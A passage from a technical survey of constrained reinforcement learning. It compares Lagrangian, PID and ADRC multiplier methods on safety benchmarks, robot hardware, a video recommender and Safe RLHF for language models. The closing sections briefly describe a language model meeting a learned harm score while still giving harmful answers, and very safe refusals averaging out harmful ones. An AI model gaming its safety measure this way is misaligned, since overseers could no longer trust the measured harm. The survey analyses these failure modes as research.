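Two older benchmarks found a trade-off between reward and cost. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared seven constrained algorithms with an unconstrained one, with every cost limit set to zero. Lagrangian methods and CPO rarely brought violations to zero. In four representative tests, the Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs but lost a lot of reward on complex robots, while CPO and its relatives kept the reward but violated the limit more. Zhao and colleagues note that Ray, Achiam and Amodei saw the same pattern in 2019 with Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium.

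GUARD expresses many of its results as a fraction of the unconstrained algorithm's cost. These fractions are enough to rank methods, but a method that removes 90% of the cost still violates a cost limit of zero. The results also changed when Zhao and colleagues replaced fixed hazards with ones that chase the robot. Most algorithms learned safer behaviour without losing reward, and the differences in safety between them grew.

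*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) mentions RCPO's assumption that all local optima are feasible and tests RCPO alongside 10 other methods, again with the limit set to zero. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and most used the same kind of small network.

| Task | RCPO's cost | CPO's cost | Lowest cost of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 13 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
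| Point Push | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Car Push | 19 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Point Goal | 12 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Car Goal | 16 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 5.1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

RCPO exceeded the cost limit on all seven tasks. On Hopper Velocity, CPO had zero cost and earned a reward of 880, compared with 470 for RCPO, so RCPO failed to find a safer policy with a higher reward. This does not show that RCPO was in a local minimum, because its average cost was already below 1, and a multiplier that needed more time to adjust would leave a similar small cost.

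On the Push and Goal tasks, no method got its average cost below 4, and the methods with the lowest costs had negative rewards. Wagner and colleagues attribute the high costs to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect every method. The policies may also contribute, because they draw each action from a bell curve whose width does not depend on the state, so a robot cannot become more precise as it approaches a hazard. Even the best policy that such a network can represent may therefore have a cost slightly above zero, in which case no multiplier could remove the remaining cost.

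Results are also mixed on operations research problems, such as planning and scheduling. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), the most stable methods were CPO, FOCOPS and a Lagrangian method built on TRPO, all of which limit how far each update can change the policy. A Lagrangian version of SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, gave the best results in two environments but seldom satisfied the constraints overall. Whether a Lagrangian method works evidently depends on more than the rule for λ.

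In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison, testing seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks with three difficulty levels each. They trained for 500 million steps, about 14 times as many as Spoor and colleagues. For each of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, they trained with ten seeds and measured the final policies over 128 episodes. The cost limit was 25.

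| Method | How it treats the cost | Tests within the limit | Tests with the best feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Plain dual update | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the cost and size of each update | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | PID rule for λ | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that rises during violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
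| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |

The plain dual update again met the limit more often than the PID rule, and nearly twice as often as a fixed penalty. It also adapted when Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35. But it rarely got the highest reward, partly for reasons unrelated to λ. On one pushing task, a tighter cap on how far PPO can change the policy per update raised the dual update's reward from at most 34 to about 81. Across most of the settings tested, its cost stayed close to the limit while its reward varied widely.

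Not all 24 tests are informative. On two of the easiest tasks, a humanoid that must crouch and a walker that must step around hazards, even PPO without any constraint met the limit, so meeting it there is not evidence that an algorithm enforces the constraint.

The Lagrangian version of SAC did better here than in *SafeOR-Gym*. It met the limit on all four tasks Tomilin and colleagues tried it on. On two of them its cost was 5.4 and 0.4, so it left most of the allowance unused and earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian.

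### Working out why a run missed its limit

If every run meets the limit, none of them ended in an infeasible local minimum. Such minima may still exist elsewhere, so a good benchmark result cannot confirm Assumption 2, which covers every local minimum. The average can also meet the limit when one of the runs does not. For example, if nine runs end at a cost of 20 and one gets stuck at 60, the average is 24, just under a limit of 25.

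When runs do miss the limit, the history of λ and the cost narrows down the cause:

| Cause | λ | Measured cost | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible local minimum | Keeps growing | Flat, above the limit | Another starting point or method meets the limit |
| Slow multiplier | Keeps growing | Falling slowly, or flat at first | A much larger λ brings the cost down |
| Oscillation | Goes up and down | Goes up and down around the limit | The average over a full cycle is close to the limit |
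| Noise | Wanders around one value | Slightly above the limit | The excess disappears with more seeds or episodes |
| Unattainable limit | Keeps growing | Flat, above the limit | Training on the cost alone also fails from every start |
| Misleading guiding cost | Keeps growing | Flat or rising | The discounted cost falls while the measured cost does not |

Noise is the easiest cause to check, so it should be checked first. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds and calculated how uncertain the average would be with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a study with few seeds can report a narrow interval around an inaccurate average.

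Oscillation is visible in the cost curve. *SGPC* (2026) describes it as common in Lagrangian methods near the limit and proposes a method that steers the policy towards states predicted to be safe. In its tests, once the cost was below the limit of 25, it mostly stayed there. Averaging the final cost of an ordinary Lagrangian run over many updates hides the oscillation, so the cost of the deployed policy needs to be measured separately.

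The effect of a slow multiplier is harder to distinguish from that of an infeasible local minimum, since λ can grow for a long time without affecting the policy. With a step size of 0.001, the cost in the two-armed problem stays at 1 for about 1,430 updates while λ rises steadily. Anyone who stopped training during those updates would see the same pattern that an infeasible local minimum produces, although this problem has none.

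A simple test is to resume training from the final policy with λ fixed at about 100 times its last value. If the cost falls below the limit, λ was increasing too slowly. If the cost doesn't change, the penalty was probably already so strong that a larger one would not help. The test is less reliable when a heavy penalty changes what the agent optimizes for, as it may have done with the Humanoid robot, so it helps to try several values of λ.

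A single run with an average cost below the limit shows that the limit is attainable, whichever algorithm produced it, as long as it used the same policy network. On PointGoal, a run with the plain update showed this for the PID rule, and on Hopper Velocity a CPO run showed it for RCPO. If every method misses the limit, that is weaker evidence that it is unattainable, because the methods may share a weakness. For example, the 11 methods that Wagner and colleagues compared all relied on sampled gradients.

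When the limit is zero, λ can only rise or stay level, as Wagner and colleagues point out. This makes the diagnosis harder, because its growth can't be used to tell whether the policy is stuck or only has an occasional accident. The size and trend of the remaining cost are more useful.

One experiment in the *CRAX* paper comes close to a direct test for traps, although Tomilin and colleagues designed it to study transfer between tasks. They trained unconstrained PPO on the hardest version of each of several tasks for half of the steps, then continued from that policy with a constrained algorithm for the other half. On a task where a robot arm must reach a target without passing over hazards, every constrained method they tried except FOCOPS ended above the cost limit when started this way. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on the same task when it trained with the constraint from the beginning.

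So whether the algorithm satisfied the limit depended on the starting point. An infeasible local minimum would produce this result, much as "always a" traps the two-step agent after it has learned to maximise its reward. But the constrained phase was also only half as long, and a policy that has finished learning one behaviour tends to explore less. Continuing training for longer with a much larger λ would help separate these explanations.

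The result matters for RCPO because its published version also learns mainly from the reward at first. However, starting from an unconstrained policy improved the results on the task where a walker has to step around hazards, because agents that trained with the constraint from the start became too cautious and left much of their cost allowance unused.

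## Benchmark tests: violations during training and in single episodes

The final policy's average cost can be below the limit even when two kinds of violation have occurred. Training may have produced many unsafe policies along the way, which matters if the learner is a physical robot. A policy that is safe on average can also exceed the limit in many individual episodes. In the two-armed problem, the best feasible policy picks arm A with probability 0.3, so 30% of its episodes have a cost of 1, more than three times the limit.

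Several methods from 2026 reduce violations during training. Some of the improvement comes from keeping the average cost well below the limit, which often lowers reward.

### Better control of a single multiplier

Stooke and colleagues made safety during training part of the problem. Their goal is to maximize the current policy's reward, provided every policy so far has met the limit. In one of their 2020 experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200. With the plain dual update, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The PID rule damped the swings and kept the cost within the limit. They reported the best Safety Gym results up to then, though in the newer comparisons by Spoor and Tomilin the plain update met the limit more often.

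Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that estimates unknown influences on a system and cancels them. Here the disturbance is everything other than λ that moves the cost, including noise and the policy's own learning. The method changes the update of λ in two ways:

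1. It uses a moving limit that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the real one. If the cost starts at 125 and the real limit is 25, a typical setting gives a temporary limit of 99 after 10 updates, 66 after 20 and 29 after 50.
2. It adds a running estimate of the disturbance to λ. A gain ω controls how fast this estimate adapts, and the algorithm sets ω from how abruptly the measured cost changes.

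Algebraically, the result is a PID rule for the excess over the moving limit, with

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁, K_D = k₂ + ω

The user chooses k₁ and k₂, which default to 0.1 and 0.01. If ω is 1, the three constants are 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01. The PID baseline used 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, so at this ω the new rule reacts ten times as strongly to accumulated violations and about 100 times as strongly to a rising cost.

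Zhang and colleagues tested three robots on four tasks each, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Each run lasted 4 million steps, or about 4,000 episodes. For four of the tasks, the table shows the share of PPO's training episodes that exceeded the limit.

| Task | Plain dual update | PID | ADRC | Average training cost with ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 34.2 |
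| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 29.4 |

ADRC reduced the share of episodes that exceeded the limit by 33% to 60% compared with PID, but a robot training on RacecarGoal would still exceed its limit in nearly 1,900 episodes. On three of the four tasks with the Ant robot, fewer than 0.5% of PPO's episodes exceeded the limit under any of the rules, so those tasks are of little use for comparing them. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience, ADRC sometimes raised the share. On CarCircle, it rose from about 39% with PID to 48% with ADRC for TD3, and from 40% to 52% for DDPG, although the average excess fell.

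The abstract gives larger reductions, of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match one comparison, PPO on RacecarGoal with k₁ lowered to 0.01:

| Measure | PID, default constants | ADRC, k₁ = 0.01 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes over the limit | 79.25% | 20.43% | 74% |
| Size of violations | 23.88 | 2.50 | 89% |
| Average cost | 46.44 | 15.42 | 67% |

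There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. An appendix table lists the same three ADRC figures under a different algorithm and task, TRPO on CarPush. The comparison may also rest on favourable runs, since ADRC's default settings score 33% in this set of tests but averaged 47% over five seeds in the main set.

The third problem is that the paper defines the size of violations as the average excess among violating episodes, but its figures don't fit that definition. With PID, the 21% of episodes without violations would need an average cost of 37, which is over the limit. The figures make sense only as averages over all episodes, so the 89% reduction in size counts the drop in frequency a second time. Dividing the figures by the share of violating episodes gives an average excess of about 30 with PID and 12 with ADRC, a reduction of 59%.

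### Whether the PID baseline had a fair chance

Zhang and colleagues used the same networks and learning rates for every rule but did not tune the rules equally. They varied three of ADRC's settings and took the headline figures from the best value of one of them. They kept the PID baseline's default constants in the main comparison.

By the paper's own theory, those defaults are poor. Its simplified model treats λ as a force that decelerates the cost. In such a model, a standard stability test requires K_P × K_D to be greater than K_I. The baseline fails this test, since 0.1 × 0.01 is only 0.001 and K_I is 0.01. ADRC passes for every positive ω. Real training is messier than the model, but a separate test on CarPush that varied only K_D fits the prediction:

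| K_D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO episodes over the limit with PID | 99.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 50.6% |

Even the best of these shares is well above ADRC's 16% in the same set of tests, and on CarButton no value of K_D helped. Better constants would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. Nobody varied K_P or K_I, so how much better ADRC is than a well-tuned PID rule remains unknown.

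The paper also tests the two parts of ADRC separately on RacecarGoal. Removing either the moving limit or the adaptive ω raised the violation rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%, still below PID's 79%. Two tables give conflicting results on which removal did more harm.

ADRC usually kept the average cost further below the limit, which alone would reduce violations. On the Hopper speed task, TRPO with PID had an average training cost of 24.4 and exceeded the limit of 25 in 39% of episodes. With ADRC, the average cost was 12.0 and only 0.9% of episodes exceeded the limit, but the average reward during training fell from 1,448 to 1,081. A fairer comparison would give the PID rule a limit of 12 and count the episodes that exceed 25.

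The new rule also helped RCPO. In three runs on Hopper, RCPO exceeded the limit in 38% of training episodes and ended with an average cost of 37.5. With ADRC controlling λ, these figures fell to 2.6% and 9.3, and the final reward fell from 1,555 to 1,249. The limit was attainable, so RCPO's original rule for adjusting λ is a more likely cause of its failure than the shape of the cost.

### A separate multiplier for every state

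Networks that output a multiplier λ(s) for each state, used to enforce limits in every state, tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace part of this oscillation to how the dual update changes the network's parameters.

Suppose the multiplier λ(s) is a weight w times a feature of the state. A gradient step changes w in proportion to the feature, so it changes λ(s) in proportion to the feature's square. If the feature is 3 in one state and 1 in another, the same violation raises the multiplier nine times as much in the first state.

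Their method, ALaM, first computes the value that each multiplier should have:

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρ × excess in s)

ALaM then trains the network to predict these targets by supervised learning. If λ(s) is 0.5, ρ is 2 and the excess is 0.2, the target is 0.9 regardless of the features. ALaM also adds a quadratic penalty of weight ρ, which responds to a violation before the network has adjusted. While violations remain large, the algorithm raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

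Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and trained it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 4 million steps with five seeds. They limited the discounted cost of future unsafe steps from each state to 0.1, rather than the strict limit of zero, to prevent overcautious behaviour. With γ = 0.99, this permits roughly a 10% chance of a single unsafe step in the near future.

In the learning curves, ALaM combined high reward with low cost more consistently than seven other methods. An otherwise identical version that updated the multiplier network by gradient ascent oscillated more, which is good evidence that the supervised targets help. The trained network also produced sensible multipliers, which rose with the robot's speed in the area around each obstacle where a fast robot can no longer brake in time. The older kind of multiplier network gave nearly every state a high multiplier at high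 speed.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the results appear only as graphs, and the overall comparison rescales each task's costs between the lowest and highest values. A method with a rescaled cost near zero had one of the lowest costs but may still have exceeded the limit. All the Lagrangian methods used SAC, which makes the comparison fairer than one between unrelated algorithms, but the paper's list of settings omits the PID constants, so readers cannot tell whether anyone tuned them.

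### Policies that can choose between separate actions

A diffusion policy refines random noise into an action over several steps. Unlike a single bell curve, it can represent a policy that swerves either left or right.

In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion policy to prefer actions with a low Lagrangian value, using a sign convention where lower is better. Early in training, the multiplier λ is small and the cost estimates are poor, so the policy often samples actions with high reward and high cost. Their method, ALGD, uses an augmented Lagrangian to counter this.

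For example, suppose the cost limit is 1 and λ is 0.2. A safe action has a predicted reward of 1 and cost of 0, and a risky one has a predicted reward of 2 and cost of 3. At a temperature of 1, the ordinary Lagrangian gives the risky action a probability of 60%. Adding a quadratic term with ρ = 1 reduces this to 19% without changing λ.

ALGD needed both the augmented Lagrangian and the diffusion policy. With the ordinary Lagrangian, λ fluctuated and the diffusion policy repeatedly broke the cost limit. SAC with an augmented Lagrangian and a Gaussian policy did not improve consistently either. ALGD met the limit on every task tested, including tasks where several other Lagrangian methods earned high rewards but broke the limit. Cheng and colleagues present these results as graphs and tested only in simulation. ALGD also averages several cost critics, so some of its stability may come from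 better cost estimates.

They claim that the quadratic term leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof assumes that every action the best policy takes has a predicted cost within the limit, which need not be true when the limit applies to an average. Suppose the two-armed problem has a third arm, C, with reward 0.25 and cost 0.3. Mixing arms A and B is still the best feasible choice, with a reward of 0.3. But with ρ = 1 and a temperature close to zero, the augmented method settles on C for any λ between about 0.72 and 0.98. It then earns a sixth less reward, but no episode exceeds the limit. A user who cares about single episodes may well prefer it.

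### Unsafe episodes of a policy that is safe on average

The ADRC experiments also measured how often the final policies exceeded the limit of 25 in single episodes:

| Task | Algorithm and rule | Average cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | PPO, PID | 22.4 | 28.0% |
| Swimmer | PPO, ADRC | 16.8 | 14.2% |
| Swimmer | TRPO, PID | 21.3 | 37.9% |
| Swimmer | TRPO, ADRC | 19.0 | 12.2% |
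| Hopper | PPO, PID | 48.2 | 30.0% |
| Hopper | PPO, ADRC | 8.2 | 24.6% |
| Hopper | TRPO, PID | 18.7 | 29.8% |
| Hopper | TRPO, ADRC | 12.9 | 11.0% |

Seven of the eight averages are within the limit, but in every row more than 10% of episodes exceed it. The difference is most striking in the sixth row, where the average cost of 8.2 is only a third of the limit, yet about a quarter of the episodes exceeded the limit. The other episodes must have had an average cost below 3, so the average probably combines very cautious behaviour with clearly unsafe behaviour, perhaps from different training runs.

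Running a policy for longer than its training episodes can expose further violations. Zhang and colleagues trained TRPO on CarCircle in episodes of 1,000 steps, then ran each final policy once for 5,000 steps. The plain update produced 496 unsafe steps, PID 320 and ADRC 132. Even ADRC averaged 26.4 unsafe steps per 1,000, slightly above the limit. One run per method is weak evidence about how the methods rank.

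Ranking policies by their worst episodes can also give a different order from ranking them by average cost. In the earlier example from Tetteh and Fleming, the policy with the lower average cost had much higher costs in its worst episodes than the other policy did.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the unused part of the cost budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget runs out. An agent that has used 24 of its 25 units can then become more careful, which an ordinary policy can't do because its input doesn't include how much has been used. In theory, a sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal policy stay within the budget with probability 1, if such a policy exists. Training often doesn't reach that optimum. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the PPO version of Sauté usually exceeded even the limit on average cost. The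 methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested in 2026 for limiting cost in the worst 10% of episodes had similar trouble on a navigation task.

### Training to a stricter limit than required

A simple precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one, such as 20 instead of 25. Theoretical guarantees of zero violation, such as the one by Ding and colleagues, rely on the same idea. If a method's final policy exceeds its training limit by at most ε, setting that limit ε below the real one keeps the expected cost within the real limit. These guarantees cover only the expected cost, so single episodes may still exceed the limit.

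Zhang and colleagues give a similar result for ADRC. In their simplified model, the cost eventually stays within a fixed distance of the training limit. For suitable constants, this distance is L/(k₁ω), where L is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change. If L = 10, k₁ = 1 and ω = 5, the distance is 2, so any training limit below 23 eventually keeps the expected cost under 25. In practice nobody knows L in advance, so they bound it using the size of each policy update and the number of sampled runs, but they call this bound conservative.

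The concavity described in the section on strong duality bounds how much reward is lost by tightening the limit. Tightening it by ε lowers the best achievable reward by at least λ*ε. The loss is also at most proportional to how far the limit moves toward the lowest possible cost. If tightening it all the way would lose 10 units of reward, tightening it halfway loses at most 5. In the two-armed problem both bounds are exact, and lowering the limit from 0.3 to 0.25 reduces the best achievable reward by 0.05.

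Actual training can lose more than that. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the cost limit on PointGoal from 25 to 10, the plain update's reward fell from 22.8 to 6.6. A robot that followed the policy trained with the limit of 25 in 39% of episodes and stood still in the rest would have an average cost of 10 and a reward of about 8.9, so part of the loss came from imperfect training. However, this mixture would be a poor choice if single episodes matter, because about two in five would have the same cost as before.

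If costs are never negative, the share of episodes that exceed the limit of 25 is at most the average cost divided by 25 (Markov's inequality). To guarantee a share below 1% from the average alone, training would have to keep the average below 0.25, a hundredth of the limit. This is a worst case, but on Hopper, TRPO with ADRC kept the share below 1% during training with an average of 12. PPO with ADRC ended with a lower average of 8.2 on the same robot and still exceeded the limit in a quarter of episodes, so no standard margin would have worked for both.

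It is safer to measure the share of unsafe episodes directly and tighten the limit until that share is acceptable. Another option is to limit the share itself by giving each episode a cost of 1 if its total cost exceeds 25. The policy then needs the running total as an input, as in Sauté RL.

### Effects on an infeasible local minimum

None of these experiments starts training from a known infeasible local minimum or tests whether a policy can escape one, so they give no direct evidence about such minima.

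There is also little reason to expect that better control of λ would free a stuck policy. Like PID, ADRC changes only the size of the multiplier, and changing that size cannot move the two-step agent away from "always a".

ADRC's theory does not exclude this case. If the policy is stuck with a constant excess e, λ rises at a rate of ωk₁e. Because the cost stays constant, the trap must be modelled as a disturbance that grows at the same rate, so L is at least ωk₁e. The guaranteed distance L/(k₁ω) is then at least e, so the guarantee does not rule out the violation. Increasing ω does not help, because L increases with it. A stricter training limit does not help either. Lowering the two-step agent's limit from 0.1 to 0.05 makes λ grow faster but leaves the policy at "always a".

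The convergence proof for ALaM assumes that the cost from every state is a convex function of the policy, which rules out local minima that are not global. The two-step agent's cost, 2p − 1.6p², is concave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual change of variables to occupancy measures is difficult to apply to limits in every state.

For ALGD, Cheng and colleagues show that the quadratic term adds two pieces to the curvature of the objective as the action varies:

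ρ∇Q_c∇Q_cᵀ + ρ(Q_c − h)∇²Q_c

Here Q_c is the predicted cost of an action and h is the limit. The first piece smooths the objective near the boundary of the safe actions, as intended. At an infeasible local minimum of Q_c, the first piece is zero and the second cannot be negative, so the quadratic term can only deepen that minimum.

A diffusion policy might escape some local optima because it samples from the whole range of actions. Suppose steering slightly left has a lower predicted cost than its neighbours but still breaks the limit, while steering hard right is safe. A policy with a narrow bell curve centred on the left would stay there, but a diffusion policy could shift most of its probability to the right as soon as the critic predicts the lower cost. Cheng and colleagues argue that bell-curve policies get stuck in this way, but they do not test this separately from the other causes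 of instability. A diffusion policy would not help the two-step agent, whose critic correctly predicts that a single switch from a to b raises the cost.

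## Applied tests: robots, recommender systems and language models

Outside the standard benchmarks, training with a learned multiplier has kept a walking humanoid robot within an energy limit and greatly reduced a language model's harmful answers. There is less evidence than for simulated tasks, because each study covers only a few limits on one or two systems. With language models, a trained network also scores how harmful each answer is, so a policy can satisfy the limit according to those scores while actually violating it.

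### Robots

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) reverses the usual roles of reward and cost. Its robots minimise a cost, such as motor power, while keeping the task reward above a minimum. The multiplier λ therefore weights the reward and rises when the reward falls short. A network outputs a separate λ for each state. Training starts with λ at its maximum, whereas RCPO starts it at zero, so the robot first learns to reach the minimum reward and then to save power.

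Bohez and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, which had to move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. Obstacles stood in front of the camera. The critic's prediction of visibility reached the required level after about 200 training steps, and the reaching score levelled off after about 2,500. By then visibility had about 20% of the weight and reaching 80%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.25. A settled λ implies only that the quantity used to update it meets the limit, and here that quantity was the critic's prediction. They do not separately report the number of steps on which the camera saw the cube.

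Their other robot test simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot that had to meet a minimum speed. With a single λ, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast before it settled. With a λ for each state, its average speed exceeded the minimum by 0.01 to 0.05 m/s at all five speeds tested.

The comparison runs with a fixed penalty appear to have reached a bad local optimum. In these runs the reward was the robot's speed, capped at the target speed, minus 0.003 per watt of power. The robot stood still at every target. The table shows both robots' scores on this penalised reward, although only the standing robot trained on it.

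| Target speed | Standing robot: power | Standing robot: score | Robot with learned λ: power | Robot with learned λ: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 36 W | −0.11 | 127 W | −0.28 |
| 0.3 m/s | 50 W | −0.15 | 90 W | 0.03 |
| 0.5 m/s | 61 W | −0.18 | 143 W | 0.07 |

At 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, walking would have scored better than standing still. This calculation assumes that the walking robot rarely drops below its target speed, but at 0.5 m/s it would have to lose half its capped reward to change the ranking. The fixed-penalty run therefore failed to find a policy that met the speed requirement and scored higher on the penalized objective, probably because the first clumsy leg movements use power before they produce any speed. The learned λ avoided this because speed had nearly all the weight at the start.

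The best hardware result comes from *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall, to walk at 0.1 m/s on at most 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 W. A second limit kept its left and right steps symmetrical. Both multipliers started at zero, and Adam, a standard optimiser, updated them with a learning rate of 0.001. After training in simulation, the policy used an average of 1.75 W on the physical robot over ten 10-second runs, compared with 3.91 W for ordinary PPO with an energy penalty and 9.12 W for a conventional model-based controller.

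The result is well below the limit, but the standard deviation was 0.85 W. If that describes differences between runs, about one run in five would exceed 2.5 W. The result also comes from runs the team selected, in which the three controllers produced similar walking speeds.

The same method's policies did slightly worse in Gazebo, a simulator they had not trained in. They exceeded their limits by 2% at 0.15 m/s and by 5% at 0.2 m/s, although they were well within them in the training simulator. Whether a policy satisfies its constraint therefore depends on the simulator used to measure it.

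*ECO* also penalises one cost while limiting another. The energy cost has a discount factor of 0.9 and the robot acts 100 times a second, so power used a tenth of a second later counts for only about a third as much. The limit of 60 J makes sense only as an undiscounted total. The mismatch probably did no harm, because walking uses power steadily and the robot could gain little by postponing its power use.

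Huang and colleagues then added limits on self-collision, foot contact velocity and foot clearance. With all five limits, none of their three algorithms brought self-collisions below the threshold. They suggest that humanoids have a small feasible region and that the critic could not predict self-collisions from its inputs. But they had set the three new thresholds to values their two-limit policy had reached, so training failed to find a policy that roughly met all five limits even though one already existed.

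Slow growth of the multiplier λ may have contributed to the failure. Adam changes a parameter by roughly its learning rate at each update, whatever the size of the violation. If the code updated λ once per iteration, λ could reach only about 2 in 2,000 iterations, and would need about 1,000 to match the fixed self-collision penalty in the two-limit version. Slow growth cannot be the whole explanation, because P3O also failed and it used a fixed weight of 1.

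Other robot studies use a similar method. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trains a six-legged robot to stand up using one multiplier per constraint, each starting at zero and updated by Adam. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (September 2026) still called constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge.

### A live test on a video platform

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) at the video company Kuaishou compared their method, TSCAC, with RCPO on real users. They wanted to maximise watch time while keeping shares, downloads and comments above a minimum. TSCAC first trains a policy to increase these interactions, then trains a second policy to increase watch time while staying close to the first.

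The table shows how each method changed user behaviour relative to the platform's default system. The team trained the policies for a few days, then froze them and measured the results within one day.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| First stage only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| TSCAC | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

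Cai and colleagues regard changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant. The company adopted TSCAC, which clearly outperformed the researchers' version of RCPO.

This is weak evidence about RCPO's dual update, however, because Cai and colleagues describe RCPO as using multipliers chosen in advance and report no rule for changing λ during training. Their baseline therefore seems to be a fixed penalty. They also give no numerical minimum for any interaction, so we can't tell whether either method satisfied its constraint. If the minimum had been the default system's level, the RCPO baseline would have violated it for comments.

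All three policies reduced comments, even the one trained only to increase interactions. The reward treated a share, a download and a comment as the same event, so extra shares could make up for lost comments. A separate minimum for comments would have prevented this, if it was attainable.

An offline test shows another weakness of combining signals. Users marked only 0.048% of the videos in the recorded data as hated. The RCPO baseline, whose single critic predicted the sum of all the signals, increased this rate by 28% compared with a policy that imitated the recorded recommendations. With a separate critic for each signal, the rate fell by 8%. A critic that learns from the sum can hardly detect a signal this rare, whatever the value of λ.

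### Language models and a learned harm cost

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which gave one dataset for a reward model and another for a cost model. The cost is positive for answers the cost model classes as harmful and negative for those it classes as harmless.

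Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, which was 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. A moving average of the cost model's outputs updates λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + ηλ(J_C − α)

The change in λ is roughly proportional to λ², so λ responds slowly to a new violation when it is small and speeds up as it grows. In the second round, λ started at 0.5 with η = 0.04. If the average cost had stayed 2 above the limit, λ would have reached 1 after 13 updates, 9 after 25 and more than 100,000 after 28. The algorithm divides the policy update by 1 + λ, so a huge λ does not make the steps larger, but it makes the model train almost entirely on the cost instead of the helpfulness reward. A run that stayed above the limit would thus become much like the earlier test of training without the reward.

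Human annotators labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. Many of the prompts were written to provoke harmful answers, and the model was not tested live with ordinary users. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4 evaluations, none matched the learned multiplier on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

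Later work has kept the two-model design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same penalty rule for models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the plain dual update with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies this method to language-model agents that work through clinical cases. It standardises the reward and each cost within the group, then combines them using the current multipliers.

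Standardising costs within a group can remove the penalty. If every answer in a group breaks a limit by the same amount, each has a standardised cost of zero, so the penalty is zero however large λ becomes. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 99% of its answers to some prompt. In 92% of groups of eight, every answer breaks the rule, and those groups give no information about how to reduce the cost. The other 8% do, so training can still reduce violations, but it could not if the model never sampled a compliant answer.

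### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on the average cost allows very safe answers to make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful. A stricter limit helps only partly, since costs of −10 and 4 satisfy even a limit of −3.

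In the earlier cases of policies that are safe on average, costs could not be negative, so an episode could at best add nothing to the total. Here, a refusal with a cost of −10 lowers the total, which can offset the cost of a harmful answer to someone else.

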